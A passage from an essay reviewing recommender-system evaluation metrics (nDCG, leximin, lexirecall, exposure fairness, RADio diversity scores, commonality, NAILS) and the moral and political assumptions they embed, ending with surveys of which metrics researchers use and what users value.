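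They conclude that people who want to rank systems as DCG does should avoid nDCG. They also compared the two metrics using a week of live data from an experiment with over 40 million users on a short-video platform. On the main feed, their version of DCG rose and fell from day to day with the number of likes and similar responses per session (a correlation of 0.98), while nDCG tended to move in the opposite direction (−0.91). But when they compared two versions of the service, both metrics generally changed in the same direction as the live result, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that nDCG picks the worse system. DCG could still be better at detecting an improvement.

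Their advice is sound for a platform that wants as many likes as possible. But dividing by each listener's best score, unlike using a total, stops someone who would enjoy many things from counting for more than someone who would enjoy only a few. Jeunen and colleagues grant that dividing can limit the influence of extreme cases. They suggest that anyone who wants this should first find a live metric that expresses the aim and then work out how to estimate it offline. This would at least make explicit an aim that dividing out of habit leaves unstated.

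### Does the average assume utilitarianism?

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, argues that researchers who judge systems by their average score are relying on utilitarian values. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, however people share it. When two systems serve the same people, the one with the higher average also has the higher total, so choosing by the average means accepting any loss to some users that a larger gain to others outweighs. Diaz calls this "an implicit value present in almost every information access experiment". (Information access covers search engines as well as recommender systems.)

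Diaz points out that other traditions disagree. Librarians' codes of ethics often include a principle of equal access, and the philosopher John Rawls defended the *difference principle*, which Diaz applies by judging a system by how well it serves the person it serves worst. Rawls argued that people choosing an arrangement without knowing which position they would occupy in it would want the worst position to be as good as possible. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a pop or a folk listener might well choose System B, to avoid ending up with 0.20.

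Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and goods such as income. His argument seems a poor fit for most music recommendations, since a disappointing playlist is much less serious than poverty. It seems to fit job recommendations better, because a poor service might deprive someone of a career. The comparison with Rawls is still useful because it gives a clear alternative to the average, though it doesn't show that the alternative is better.

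When systems are compared only by their worst-served user, most tie at zero, because nearly every system fails at least one user completely. Diaz tested 21 systems on each of three datasets, covering films, beers and books, and all 21 tied on every dataset. This comparison can also miss an obvious improvement. If one system scores 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for three users and another scores 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the first is better for one user and worse for none, but the two tie because their lowest scores are equal.

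Diaz therefore uses a method from the economist Amartya Sen called *leximin*, short for lexicographic minimum. It works like putting words in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

1. For each system, sort the users' scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the two lowest scores. If they differ, the system with the higher one wins.
3. If they are equal, compare the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on until two scores differ.
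4. If all the scores are equal, the systems tie.

In the example with three users, both systems have a lowest score of 0.1, so the evaluator then compares 0.9 with 0.8, and the first system wins. In the example with ten listeners, B wins at once because 0.70 is higher than 0.20.

Leximin removed nearly all the ties in Diaz's tests. On data from 24 search engine competitions, it often ranked systems quite differently from the average. One system fell from 6th place by the average to 36th by leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th. The two rankings agreed more on the recommendation datasets. Diaz's correlations imply that, of 210 possible pairs of systems, the two methods ordered 34 differently for films, 24 for beers and 9 for books. A researcher choosing between two book recommenders would therefore seldom have made a different choice by using the Rawlsian method instead of the utilitarian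 average.

Leximin has an obvious fault too, because it lets a tiny gain for the worst-served user outweigh any loss to everyone else. It would favour a system that scored 0.1 for each of three users over one that scored 0.25 for two of them and 0 for the third. The user who decides the result might also be someone no system could please, or someone whose log is full of cartoons her children watched. Diaz proposes a compromise in which the evaluator compares averages over small groups of neighbouring scores instead of single scores. This is the same as leximin if each group holds one score, and the same as the ordinary average if one group holds them all. The evaluator still has to choose the group size, which determines how much the comparison favours badly served users.

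Diaz considers the average appropriate for a company trying to maximise engagement. The average and leximin always rank systems in the same order if each user's score can take only two values, such as 1 if at least one good item appeared in the top ten and 0 if none did.

### Recall and the worst-served user

Diaz and colleagues connected recall to Rawls by proving a link between one form of it and the worst-served user. A service seldom knows exactly what someone wants. Two people with the same listening history may want different songs, and so may one person on different evenings. Diaz and colleagues therefore treat the relevant items as things somebody might want, and consider every possible user who wants at least one of them. If three songs are relevant, there are seven such users: three who want one song, three who want two, and one who wants all three.

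Suppose the three songs come at positions 1, 2 and 10. The user who wants only the last song gets an nDCG of 0.29. The next worst-served is the one who wants the second and last songs, with 0.56. The general proof has three steps:

1. A user's score is at least the credit earned by the lowest-placed item she wants, because finding other items above it can't make her worse off. (This is a property of nDCG and of the other metrics the proof covers.)
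2. None of the items she wants comes lower than the last relevant item in the list, so her score is at least the credit earned at that position.
3. The user who wants only that last item gets exactly this score, so nobody does worse than she does.

A metric based on the position of the last relevant item therefore measures how well the list serves the worst-served possible user. Diaz and colleagues call this metric *total search efficiency* and treat it as recall in its purest sense, since it reflects how far someone would have to look to find everything relevant. A similar proof applies to the provider who gets the least exposure.

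The proof is correct, but it concerns imaginary users who might lie behind a single request, so it doesn't show how well a music service serves its actual folk listeners. It also doesn't apply to recall as researchers usually calculate it, from the first ten or thousand items. Diaz and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random rankings and checked how often each metric identified the ranking that was better for the worst-served possible user. Total search efficiency always did. Recall over the first thousand items did worse than guessing, largely because items below that point don't affect it, and nDCG was right about 55% of the time. Researchers who report ordinary recall therefore can't cite this proof as evidence that they are looking after the people a system serves worst.

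Total search efficiency also produces many ties, because most systems list only some of the relevant items. Diaz and colleagues break these ties with *lexirecall*, a version of leximin. The evaluator compares the positions of the last relevant item in two lists and, if they are the same, moves up to the relevant item before it. Suppose one list has its relevant songs at positions 1, 5 and 10 and another has them at 3, 4 and 10. The last songs tie at 10, and the second list wins because its next song is at 4 rather than 5. The first list scores higher on nDCG, 0.79 to 0.57, because it has a relevant song at the top. Someone who wants one good song quickly should prefer the first list, while someone who wants to be sure of finding a particular song has some reason to prefer the second.

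On real search and recommendation data, lexirecall and ordinary recall mostly rated the same list as better, but lexirecall produced far fewer ties. It was also better at detecting statistically significant differences between systems when the lists were long, but not when they were short. This is a serious limitation for recommender systems, which usually show people only a few items. Diaz and colleagues stress that any such method needs thorough records of what is relevant. If nobody has discovered a song, no one will notice that a system ranks it last, so even a test designed to find the worst-served users may miss the listeners with the least familiar tastes.

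### The reply that an average is only a summary

Many researchers would not expect calculating a mean to involve taking a position in moral philosophy. They could reply that the mean is only a summary, and that a newspaper can report a country's average income without implying that the distribution of income doesn't matter. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz think people rely on the mean too much, but they acknowledge that it indicates a typical value, behaves predictably in large samples, and lets researchers rank systems unambiguously.

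This is a good defence of reporting the mean but a weaker defence of using it to choose a system. A team that always launches the system with the higher mean will launch System A, and so let the gains of eight listeners outweigh the losses of two, whatever its members think of utilitarianism.

But the team needn't be utilitarian. It may care only about revenue, which might rise with total use. A utilitarian might even disagree with the team's choice, because she wants to add up well-being, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. If dropping from 0.70 to 0.20 ruins the service for folk listeners, while pop listeners barely notice the rise from 0.75 to 0.90, then B produces more total well-being and she should choose it. She might also prefer the geometric mean, which gives an extra 0.1 more weight when a person's score is low. Choosing by the ordinary mean requires a narrower assumption than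 utilitarianism, that an extra 0.1 is worth the same to everyone, however well the system already serves them. That assumption has no better support than the similar assumption that star ratings are evenly spaced.

So Diaz is right that the average involves judging how to weigh one person's gains against another's, though "utilitarian" isn't quite the right name for it. That judgement is an assumption built into the average, but we can't tell from the formula why a team uses it. Jeunen and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted nDCG because it was easy to use. If so, few of them considered whether every listener should have the same maximum score. We also can't tell from the formula whether anyone is harmed. A folk listener's score of 0.20 means that few of the songs she had played appeared near the top of her list. She may be delighted with the unfamiliar songs she got instead, or she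 may get her music from friends.

A less contentious remedy is to report more than the average. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz would add how the scores are spread, how different groups fare, and who gains or loses when a new system replaces an old one. In their film experiment, the newer algorithm had a slightly higher mean at a patience of 0.8 and was better for most users, but about 30% got worse recommendations. Most of the improvement in the mean went to women, for whom the older algorithm had worked less well than for men. Men did no worse on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different samples, the overall improvement was unstable, but the gap between women and men consistently narrowed.

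A team that looked only at whether the rise in the mean was statistically significant would have rejected the newer algorithm and missed the gain for women. But a researcher who compares enough groups will eventually find one that benefits by chance, and Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz warn against searching for such results. Reporting results by group also makes it harder to say which system is best. A developer who read the three researchers' full results would have to decide whether better recommendations for women justified worse ones for nearly a third of users.

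## What fairness and diversity scores assume about providers and society

Researchers introduced fairness and diversity metrics partly to measure what accuracy leaves out, such as how artists fare and whether readers see more than one side of an argument. These metrics also depend on value judgements, because someone must first decide what a fair share of attention is, or which differences between items matter. People with different ideas about fairness or democracy will decide differently.

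### Two rules for sharing attention

The order of a list affects the people listed as well as the people reading it. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure an item's exposure by the chance that a user looks at it. With the usual nDCG discount, that chance falls from 1 at position 1 to 0.36 at position 6. If the order varies between users, the item's exposure is its average across users.

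Their main example is a website that ranks six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. Three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance serves the employers best and puts all three men at the top. The women's average exposure is then 0.39, 45% less than the men's 0.71, although the two groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03.

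Singh and Joachims consider two rules that would prevent this:

- *Equal exposure* requires the average exposure of the items in each group to be the same.
- *Proportional exposure* requires each group's average exposure, divided by its average relevance, to be the same.

For these applicants the two rules have similar results, because the men and women are almost equally relevant. In a nearly identical example, equal exposure reduced the employers' DCG by less than half a percent. But equal exposure ignores relevance, so if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still require the same ranking, and about half the applicants near the top would suit hardly any employer.

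The rules conflict when one group has more of the relevant items. Suppose a music service has 100 tracks from major labels and 100 from independent ones, and recommends ten at a time to listeners with similar tastes. These listeners would enjoy 50 of the tracks, 40 (80%) from major labels and 10 (20%) from independent ones. The service recommends only tracks they would enjoy, and treats all such tracks from the same type of label alike.

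| Share of total exposure | Equal exposure | Proportional exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All major-label tracks | 50% | 80% |
| All independent tracks | 50% | 20% |
| Each relevant major-label track | 1.25% | 2% |
| Each relevant independent track | 5% | 2% |

No ranking can satisfy both rules, because the two groups have different average relevance, 0.4 and 0.1. Groups with the same average exposure can have the same ratio of exposure to relevance only if their average relevance is also the same.

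Equal exposure reflects the idea that neither group should have an advantage. Someone might defend it by arguing that listeners prefer major-label music because major labels can afford to advertise. Proportional exposure reflects the idea that equally good tracks deserve an equal chance, whoever released them. A major-label musician could object that equal exposure gives an independent track four times the attention of a major-label track that listeners like just as much.

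Proportional exposure is only as fair as the relevance judgements it uses. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small advantage might exist because 3% of employers are biased against women, a problem they set aside. If so, the rule would pass the employers' bias on to the applicants. Estimating relevance from past plays would similarly favour artists who are already popular.

Someone also has to choose the groups. A ranking that is fair to independent labels may still be unfair to women, or to a particular musician. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a stricter rule called equity of attention, which gives each item attention in proportion to its relevance. A single list can't achieve this, because one of two equally relevant tracks has to come first, so the rule applies to total attention over a series of lists. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*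 (2020) defines a metric that can express either of Singh and Joachims's rules. It measures how far actual exposure is from a target that the evaluator supplies.

Singh and Joachims don't think one definition of fairness suits every use. They point out that we might not want to give strong rights to library books when somebody is trying to find one, but job applicants are different. This seems right, so the claim that a system is fair is incomplete until someone says which rule it satisfies and for which groups.

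### Fairness scores that mislead

An evaluator who has chosen a definition of fairness can still pick a formula that measures it badly. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) examined the formulas researchers use and found serious flaws in many.

One common flaw is that a score can't reach the ends of its scale. *Jain's index*, which researchers borrowed from the study of computer networks, measures how evenly a system recommends the items in a catalogue. In theory it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest:

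Jain's index = (total recommendations)² / (number of items × sum of the squared counts for each item)

Suppose a service has ten songs and recommends three to each of two listeners. The fairest thing it can do is recommend six different songs once each, which scores 36 / (10 × 6), or 0.6. The least fair is to recommend the same three songs to both listeners, which scores 36 / (10 × 12), or 0.3. A manager who saw a score of 0.6 might ask the engineers to make the system fairer, even though no fairer result is possible. Rampisela rescales such measures so that the least fair and fairest results a system can actually produce fall at the two ends of the scale.

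Rampisela found other faults in the formulas:

- A measure called qualification fairness counts only whether the system ever recommends an item, so a song recommended once counts as much as one recommended a million times.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its recommendations, involves the logarithm of each item's share. It has no value if the system never recommends some item, which happens often.
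- Another measure gives the best possible score to any set of recommendations at all, for certain numbers of users, items and recommendations.

The measures also differed when Rampisela applied them to data. Some gave nearly perfect scores to systems that shared exposure very unevenly. Rampisela cites earlier work that compared two measures, both running from 0 (fairest) to 1. One gave a set of systems scores of 0 to 0.04, while the other gave the same systems scores of 0.6 to 1. A company could appear very fair by reporting the first measure.

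Comparing groups can hide unfairness within them. In one of Rampisela's examples, a group of 11 users had an average nDCG of 0.55 and a group of 901 users had 0.47. The *Gini index*, which is 0 when all scores are equal, was 0.04 between the two groups but 0.45 across individual users, so the system served the groups almost equally well but some users far better than others. The same pattern appeared in tests of eight recommender systems on three datasets.

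Most of these flaws are mistakes that people with different values could agree to fix. But the choice between comparing groups and comparing individuals depends on which inequality someone thinks matters. The assumption that users should get equally good recommendations also depends on values. Rampisela cites Deldjoo and colleagues, who argue that people who pay for a service should get better recommendations than people who don't. A metric that rewards equality would count this as unfair.

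### What list diversity leaves out

The usual diversity metric is *intra-list diversity*, the average distance between all pairs of items in a list, where distance is a number for how different two items are. For news, this distance usually depends on the articles' topics or words.

A diverse list is useful when a system doesn't know what someone wants. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, give the example of a search for "orange", which should bring up the colour, the fruit, the telecoms company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia. A list with all of these is more likely to include the one the person meant.

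The same metric can miss what an editor means by diverse news. Suppose articles on different topics have a distance of 1 and articles on the same topic a distance of 0. A list with one article each about football, baking and a celebrity wedding scores 1. A list with three articles about the national budget, by a minister, an opposition politician and a trade unionist, scores 0. Although the first list has more variety, the second would help a voter more.

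Average distance also does not measure whether different readers see the same stories, how the list compares with the news available that day, or who gets to speak. Researchers could capture disagreement about the budget by defining distance by viewpoint instead of topic. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this option in *RADio* but note that researchers seldom use it. Even a viewpoint-based metric would treat all disagreements alike, though an editor may care more about some than others.

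### Four ideas of democracy

RADio is a set of metrics for judging whether news recommendations serve a democracy. It builds on work by Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, who described what news recommenders should do according to four theories of democracy. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues summarise them as follows:

- In the *liberal* model, citizens know best what they need, and a recommender should help them follow their own interests. It is acceptable for someone to read mostly about cats and celebrities if that is her choice.
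- In the *participatory* model, citizens have a part to play in running their community. They should hear about the same important topics, in language they can follow, and see the main political views in proportion to their support.
- In the *deliberative* model, citizens reach decisions by comparing arguments. They should see competing views given equal space, in a calm and impartial tone.
- In the *critical* model, existing debate favours the powerful. A recommender should promote marginalised voices, including angry and emotional ones.

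Each of RADio's five metrics measures the difference between the distribution of a person's recommendations, such as the share of articles on each topic, and a reference distribution. A high score means a large difference. The table shows which score on each metric fits each model, with a dash where the metric isn't relevant to the model.

| Metric | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
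|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics recommended to a reader and topics she has read about | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | How hard the recommended articles are to read and how hard her past reading was | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News stories recommended to one reader and to another | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the recommended articles and in all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
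| Representation | Political views in the recommended articles and in all available articles | – | Reflect the balance | Equal | Reverse the balance |
| Alternative voices | Mentions of minority and majority people in the recommended articles and in all available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

A service that gave readers only their favourite topics would therefore do well under the liberal model and badly under the participatory one. RADio has no overall score because it leaves the choice of model to the news organisation.

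### Working out a divergence

RADio measures the difference between two distributions with a formula called the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose that, in the articles available today, 80% of mentions of political parties are of Party A and 20% are of Party B. A recommender gives a reader articles in which each party gets 50%. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the two distributions. The average of 80/20 and 50/50 is 65/35.
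2. Measure how far each distribution is from this average. For each party, multiply its share by the base-2 logarithm of its share divided by the average share, then add the results. For 80/20 this is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or 0.078. For 50/50 it is 0.068.
3. Take the mean of these two numbers, which is 0.073.
4. Take the square root, which is 0.27.

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. RADio can also give more weight to articles near the top of the list. By default the first article counts ten times as much as the tenth.

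In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues give each model its own target for political views. The participatory target matches the available articles (80/20), the deliberative target is equal (50/50), and the critical target reverses the balance (20/80). Applying RADio's formula to three possible recommenders gives these distances, where lower is better:

| Recommender's balance of Party A and Party B | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
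|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50/50 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20/80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

The first recommender scores perfectly under the participatory model and worst of the three under the critical model, even though its articles are the same. The score depends on an assumed value, which is easy to find because someone had to write down the target.

RADio itself always compares the political views in recommendations with those in the available articles, and the chosen model determines how large the difference should be. This is riskier because a divergence measures how far apart two distributions are but not in which direction. A recommender that never mentioned Party B would have a balance of 100/0, which is 0.33 from the available articles, compared with 0.27 for the 50/50 recommender. An editor following the critical model would look for a high score and therefore prefer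 the recommender that left out the smaller party. Activation has a similar problem, since an unusually calm list could also score high. The 2020 version of that metric avoided this by giving negative scores to lists that were calmer than the available articles.

### From theory to data

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried RADio on records of what people read on MSN News over six weeks in 2019. They compared four neural network recommenders with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 on representation, and the random selection scored 0.26. On alternative voices, the neural recommenders scored about 0.04 and the random selection 0.07.

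The critical model calls for high scores on both metrics, so the random selection did best. Vrijenhoek and colleagues rightly don't recommend it for that purpose. A random selection has no tendency to favour minorities, so its high score can't mean that it promotes them.

They also suggest that the neural recommenders would suit a broadcaster with participatory aims, partly because they scored lower than the random selection on fragmentation. But the recommenders still scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.94 for the random selection, so two readers typically saw very different stories. The list of popular articles also scored 0.89, so perhaps much of the difference between readers came from which articles were available when each person visited.

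Some of the measures are crude. The software counted a person named in an article as a minority voice if it couldn't match the name to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include a white male accountant who witnessed a car crash and exclude a famous activist from a persecuted minority. The formula also treats two left-wing parties as if they differed from each other as much as either does from the far right. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call their software an imperfect approximation and say they had no correct answers to check it against.

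The link between the theories and the scores isn't settled either. The 2020 paper calls for low fragmentation under the critical model, while RADio's table lists no preference. Two people could therefore agree on a theory of democracy and still disagree about which scores it requires.

Later researchers have kept the metrics but interpreted them carefully. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the scores are not inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025) prints a row of target values above its results so that readers can see what the researchers were aiming for. This simple practice would help with most metrics.

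### Commonality

Most diversity metrics average scores across users, so one person's varied recommendations can make up for another's narrow ones. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) proposes a metric designed to avoid this, which measures how well a system acquaints every user with chosen categories of music, films or books.

The commonality metric starts with each user's familiarity with a category, which is the share of its items that she is likely to see before she stops looking down the list. It then multiplies all users' familiarity scores together. Suppose a category contains four West African films and a service has two users. If each user sees two of the films, both have a familiarity of 0.5, and the commonality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one user sees all four and the other sees none, the commonality is 1 × 0, or 0. The average familiarity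 is 0.5 in both cases.

The idea of commonality comes from public service broadcasting. Broadcasters such as the BBC have traditionally tried to reach everyone and to show different parts of society to one another. Ferraro and colleagues argue that people in a diverse democracy need some shared experience of one another's cultures, and that personalised recommendations don't provide it. Someone who thinks a music service should simply play people what they like has no reason to want a high commonality score.

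The result depends on who chooses the categories. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose them, guided by a "value community" of people who know and care about a type of music, film or literature. They reject choosing categories by statistics alone, because a category can be rare without being worth promoting. In their experiments, however, they chose the categories themselves, such as works by women and non-binary people, independent productions and works from outside the West. The experiments show how the formula behaves, but not what a real community would choose or whether its members would agree.

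The metric also contains smaller judgements. It treats everyone as having the same knowledge at the start, so showing a West African film to a devoted fan counts as much as showing it to a newcomer. To combine categories, Ferraro and colleagues rank the systems separately for each category and add up the ranks, so a category with a handful of films has as much influence as one with hundreds.

Ferraro and colleagues tested commonality on films, music and books. It ranked systems quite differently from nDCG but agreed fairly closely with a version of average list distance based on genre. The correlations between commonality and this distance metric imply that they put roughly 87% to 93% of pairs of systems in the same order. Ferraro and colleagues consider commonality a useful addition because the correlation is far from perfect and the two metrics measure different things. That is true, but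 a researcher choosing between two existing systems would usually make the same choice with either metric.

They acknowledge that there is no later outcome against which to check commonality, whereas a company can check whether clicks predict how many subscribers stay. Researchers could in principle study whether people who share more culture become more tolerant of one another, but until someone does, the case for the metric rests on argument alone.

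### Ranking news by an editor's target

The metrics discussed so far are only used to evaluate a system. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes NAILS, a method that changes what an existing news recommender recommends so that its mix of categories moves towards a target.

The system first estimates how likely each reader is to click each article. NAILS multiplies this estimate by the target share of the article's category divided by the category's current share. Suppose crime makes up 30% of recommendations and the editors want 18%, while opinion makes up 1% and they want 3%. NAILS then multiplies each crime article's estimate by 0.6 and each opinion article's by 3. For a reader choosing between a crime article at 0.9 and an opinion article at 0.1, the new values are 0.54 and 0.30, which become 0.64 and 0.36 when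 rescaled to add up to 1. The crime article still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin.

Kruse and colleagues tested this on records from *Ekstra Bladet*, a Danish newspaper, using two targets. The editorial target copied the mix of categories in the lists of articles that editors had compiled for the recommender to choose from. The uniform target gave every category the same share, although 23% of the dataset's articles were entertainment and only 3% were opinion. Moving towards the editorial target slightly improved the system's ability to rank clicked articles above others, while moving towards the uniform target generally reduced it.

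This suggests that a newspaper can follow editorial values without losing clicks, but the evidence is limited. It comes from an offline test, and readers could only click on articles that the editors had made available. The editorial target was also a guess at what the editors wanted, based on the articles they had supplied. An editor may include plenty of celebrity news because it is cheap to produce, but still want people to read more politics.

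A target mix can also apply to each reader or only to the readership as a whole. Kruse and colleagues compared NAILS with an older method called CaliRec, which builds each reader's list to match the target. CaliRec came much closer to the target for individual readers, but NAILS came closer when the researchers pooled everyone's recommendations. A newspaper could therefore meet its target overall while some people read only about crime and others only about politics. An editor with deliberative aims might not accept this, because people can't weigh arguments they never see.

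### Whether these metrics impose an editor's politics

Someone who opens a news app to check the football results might resent an editor's decision that she needs more minority voices. The critical target in the example above gives Party B 80% of the mentions when it has only 20% in the available articles. If Party B is a small party of the left or right, its opponents will call this propaganda, even if the provider calls it diversity. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) cites research which found that audiences had "limited appetite" for extreme versions of the critical model.

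Defenders of these metrics can reply that every news recommender produces some balance of parties, topics and voices. If a system ranks articles by expected clicks, the balance depends on what people click, and this may also help one party more than another. Newspaper editors have always decided what went on the front page. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues stress that no model of democracy is inherently better than the others. In SIDN Fund's *Making news recommendations measurably more diverse*, Vrijenhoek describes democracy as a complex concept that people interpret in different ways. An organisation that wants to leave the choice to its readers can adopt the liberal model. *Recommenders with a mission* adds that any system that promotes some voices over others should be explicit about its criteria and open to audit.

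This is a good reply to the charge that the metrics bring politics into something that was neutral, but it doesn't show that editors have the right to choose for everyone else. A reader may accept that no ranking is neutral and still prefer one based on her own clicks because she values autonomy, which is also a reason to use engagement metrics. Meese and Herbertson would give the public more say by asking a representative sample to rate the value of news stories.

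How an organisation uses the metric also matters. A broadcaster that publishes its representation score imposes nothing on anyone and gives its critics a figure to argue about. Using the same target to rank articles, as NAILS does, affects what people read and so needs a stronger justification. A newspaper can probably provide one, since readers who dislike its editors' judgement can buy another paper. Justifying it would be harder for a platform that most people in a country rely on for news.

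## Surveys of what researchers measure and what people say they want

A formula shows the assumptions built into a metric, but not how many researchers use it or whether anyone else cares about the same things. To find out, some researchers have counted the metrics used in published papers, and others have asked the people who use or build recommender systems what matters to them.

### Which metrics papers use

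Bauer, Zangerle and Said (2024), in *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation*, reviewed research from 2017 to 2022 on how to evaluate recommender systems. They searched a large index of computing papers by keyword, screened 339 results and kept 57. Precision appeared in 22 of the 57 papers (39%), nDCG in 20 (35%) and recall in 17 (30%). Of the 40 metrics they list by name, 23 appeared in only one paper.

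Few papers measured outcomes for providers. According to the review's list, 38 papers used at least one accuracy metric. Five measured how widely a system spread its recommendations over the catalogue, for example by the share of items it ever recommended. Only one of those five also checked whether unpopular items got a fair chance. None of the 40 metrics on the list measures effects on society, such as the quality of public debate. The list leaves out the metrics that some papers created themselves.

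Bauer and colleagues report that 42 papers (74%) used three metrics or fewer, and Said and colleagues repeat the figure as evidence of a shallow evaluation culture. But the 42 include ten papers that used no metrics, mostly because they were literature reviews. Without those ten, the share falls only slightly, to 32 of 47 papers (68%), and 18 of the 47 (38%) used just one metric, so the criticism still holds.

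A bigger problem is that the review left out papers that simply propose and test a new recommender system. Bauer and colleagues say their figures therefore can't describe recommender research as a whole. People who write about evaluation probably think harder about metrics than most, so ordinary papers may be narrower still. On the other hand, the search returned nothing from CHI, CSCW or IUI, three conferences on how people use computers. An interview study described below appeared in the CSCW proceedings in 2022, but its keywords don't include "evaluation" or "method", so the search couldn't have found it.

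Diaz and colleagues counted a broader set of papers but looked only at recall. They found that, on average, a third of the full papers at RecSys, the field's main conference, have measured recall since the conference began. This is close to the 30% in the review, which suggests that papers about evaluation are not very unusual in how often they measure recall.

None of these counts is recent. The review stops at 2022. Said and colleagues wrote in 2025 that standard practice had "changed little", but they took their figures on metrics from that review.

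### Whether researchers give reasons

The reviews count metrics but not researchers' reasons for choosing them. In the seminar report that Bauer, Said and Zangerle (2024) edited, a working group on offline tests writes that researchers often don't justify their metrics beyond pointing out that others used them. The group's members are experienced researchers describing what they read, but they give no figure, so "often" could mean a third of papers or nearly all of them.

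Bauer and colleagues also include a talk in which Robin Burke observes that the field has little consensus on how to measure benefits to anyone except the consumer. This could explain part of the pattern, because a researcher who wants to measure what artists gain has to invent a metric and defend it instead of copying a standard one, as they could for accuracy.

Researchers may also use a metric because their readers expect it. Said and colleagues say they have several examples of peer reviewers objecting to research about people or evaluation because it didn't improve an algorithm. The available data also limits what researchers can measure. MovieLens 1M, a collection of a million film ratings, is the most popular dataset in the review of 57 papers and is used in 19 of them. It includes details such as each film's genre and each viewer's age, but not what a film earned its makers, so researchers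 who rely on it can't measure those earnings.

So the metric in a paper is poor evidence of what its authors value. To learn what researchers value, someone has to read what they write or ask them.

### What machine-learning papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope.

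The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they found them, for a total of 59. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how fully it discussed possible harm.

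| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Praise for performance | 96% |
| Praise for generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Praise for efficiency | 84% |
| Praise for novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| A rigorous argument linking the work to such a need | 4% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |
| Any mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

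Pairs of readers coded 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time when labelling sentences, but chance agreement inflates this figure because most of the possible values are absent from most sentences. A statistic that allows for chance agreement gave 0.45 for the values in each paper, which is moderate, 0.60 for the grades on society's needs, and 0.79 for the grades on harm. The finding that influential papers seldom mention society is therefore more secure than the exact percentages for individual values.

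Birhane and colleagues found that papers consistently measured performance by averaging over individual predictions, weighted equally, and never discussed an alternative. Researchers who average nDCG over users make a similar choice. The finding supports the suspicion that people use the average out of habit, without considering who gains and loses by it.

Birhane and colleagues go further, concluding that the field defines its leading values in ways that benefit those who are already powerful. They point out that 84% of the papers valued efficiency but only 15% of those valued needing few resources, and that papers tended to present efficiency as a way to build larger systems. This is good evidence of why researchers wanted efficiency but weaker evidence of who benefits, since a faster method can also help a laboratory with one computer, whether or not the paper mentions it.

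The sample ends in 2019 and covers machine learning in general, although at least one of the papers is about predicting film ratings at Netflix. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used word lists to detect the same values automatically. Researchers in fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Researchers who study how people use computers were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. In fields related to AI, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

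The larger sample has a drawback. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favours values that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues found that authors more often imply a value than state it, for instance by writing that they "propose a technique", which implies novelty. Almost anyone with a new method writes something like this, so the phrase may only reflect how abstracts are usually written. Jiang and colleagues interpret the increase over time as researchers expressing their values more clearly, which need not mean that the values themselves changed.

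### What users and practitioners say

Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users of recommender systems and 10 practitioners. They asked about Chinese platforms like Meituan, where people find restaurants, trips and entertainment. Each section of these platforms shows users a long list of recommended businesses, and most people choose from this list instead of searching.

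Chen and colleagues drew up a list of values from earlier research and from focus groups with researchers and frequent users, and kept revising it during the study. They settled on five: recommendation quality (which includes accuracy, diversity and novelty), privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. They define transparency as letting users understand how and why the system made a recommendation.

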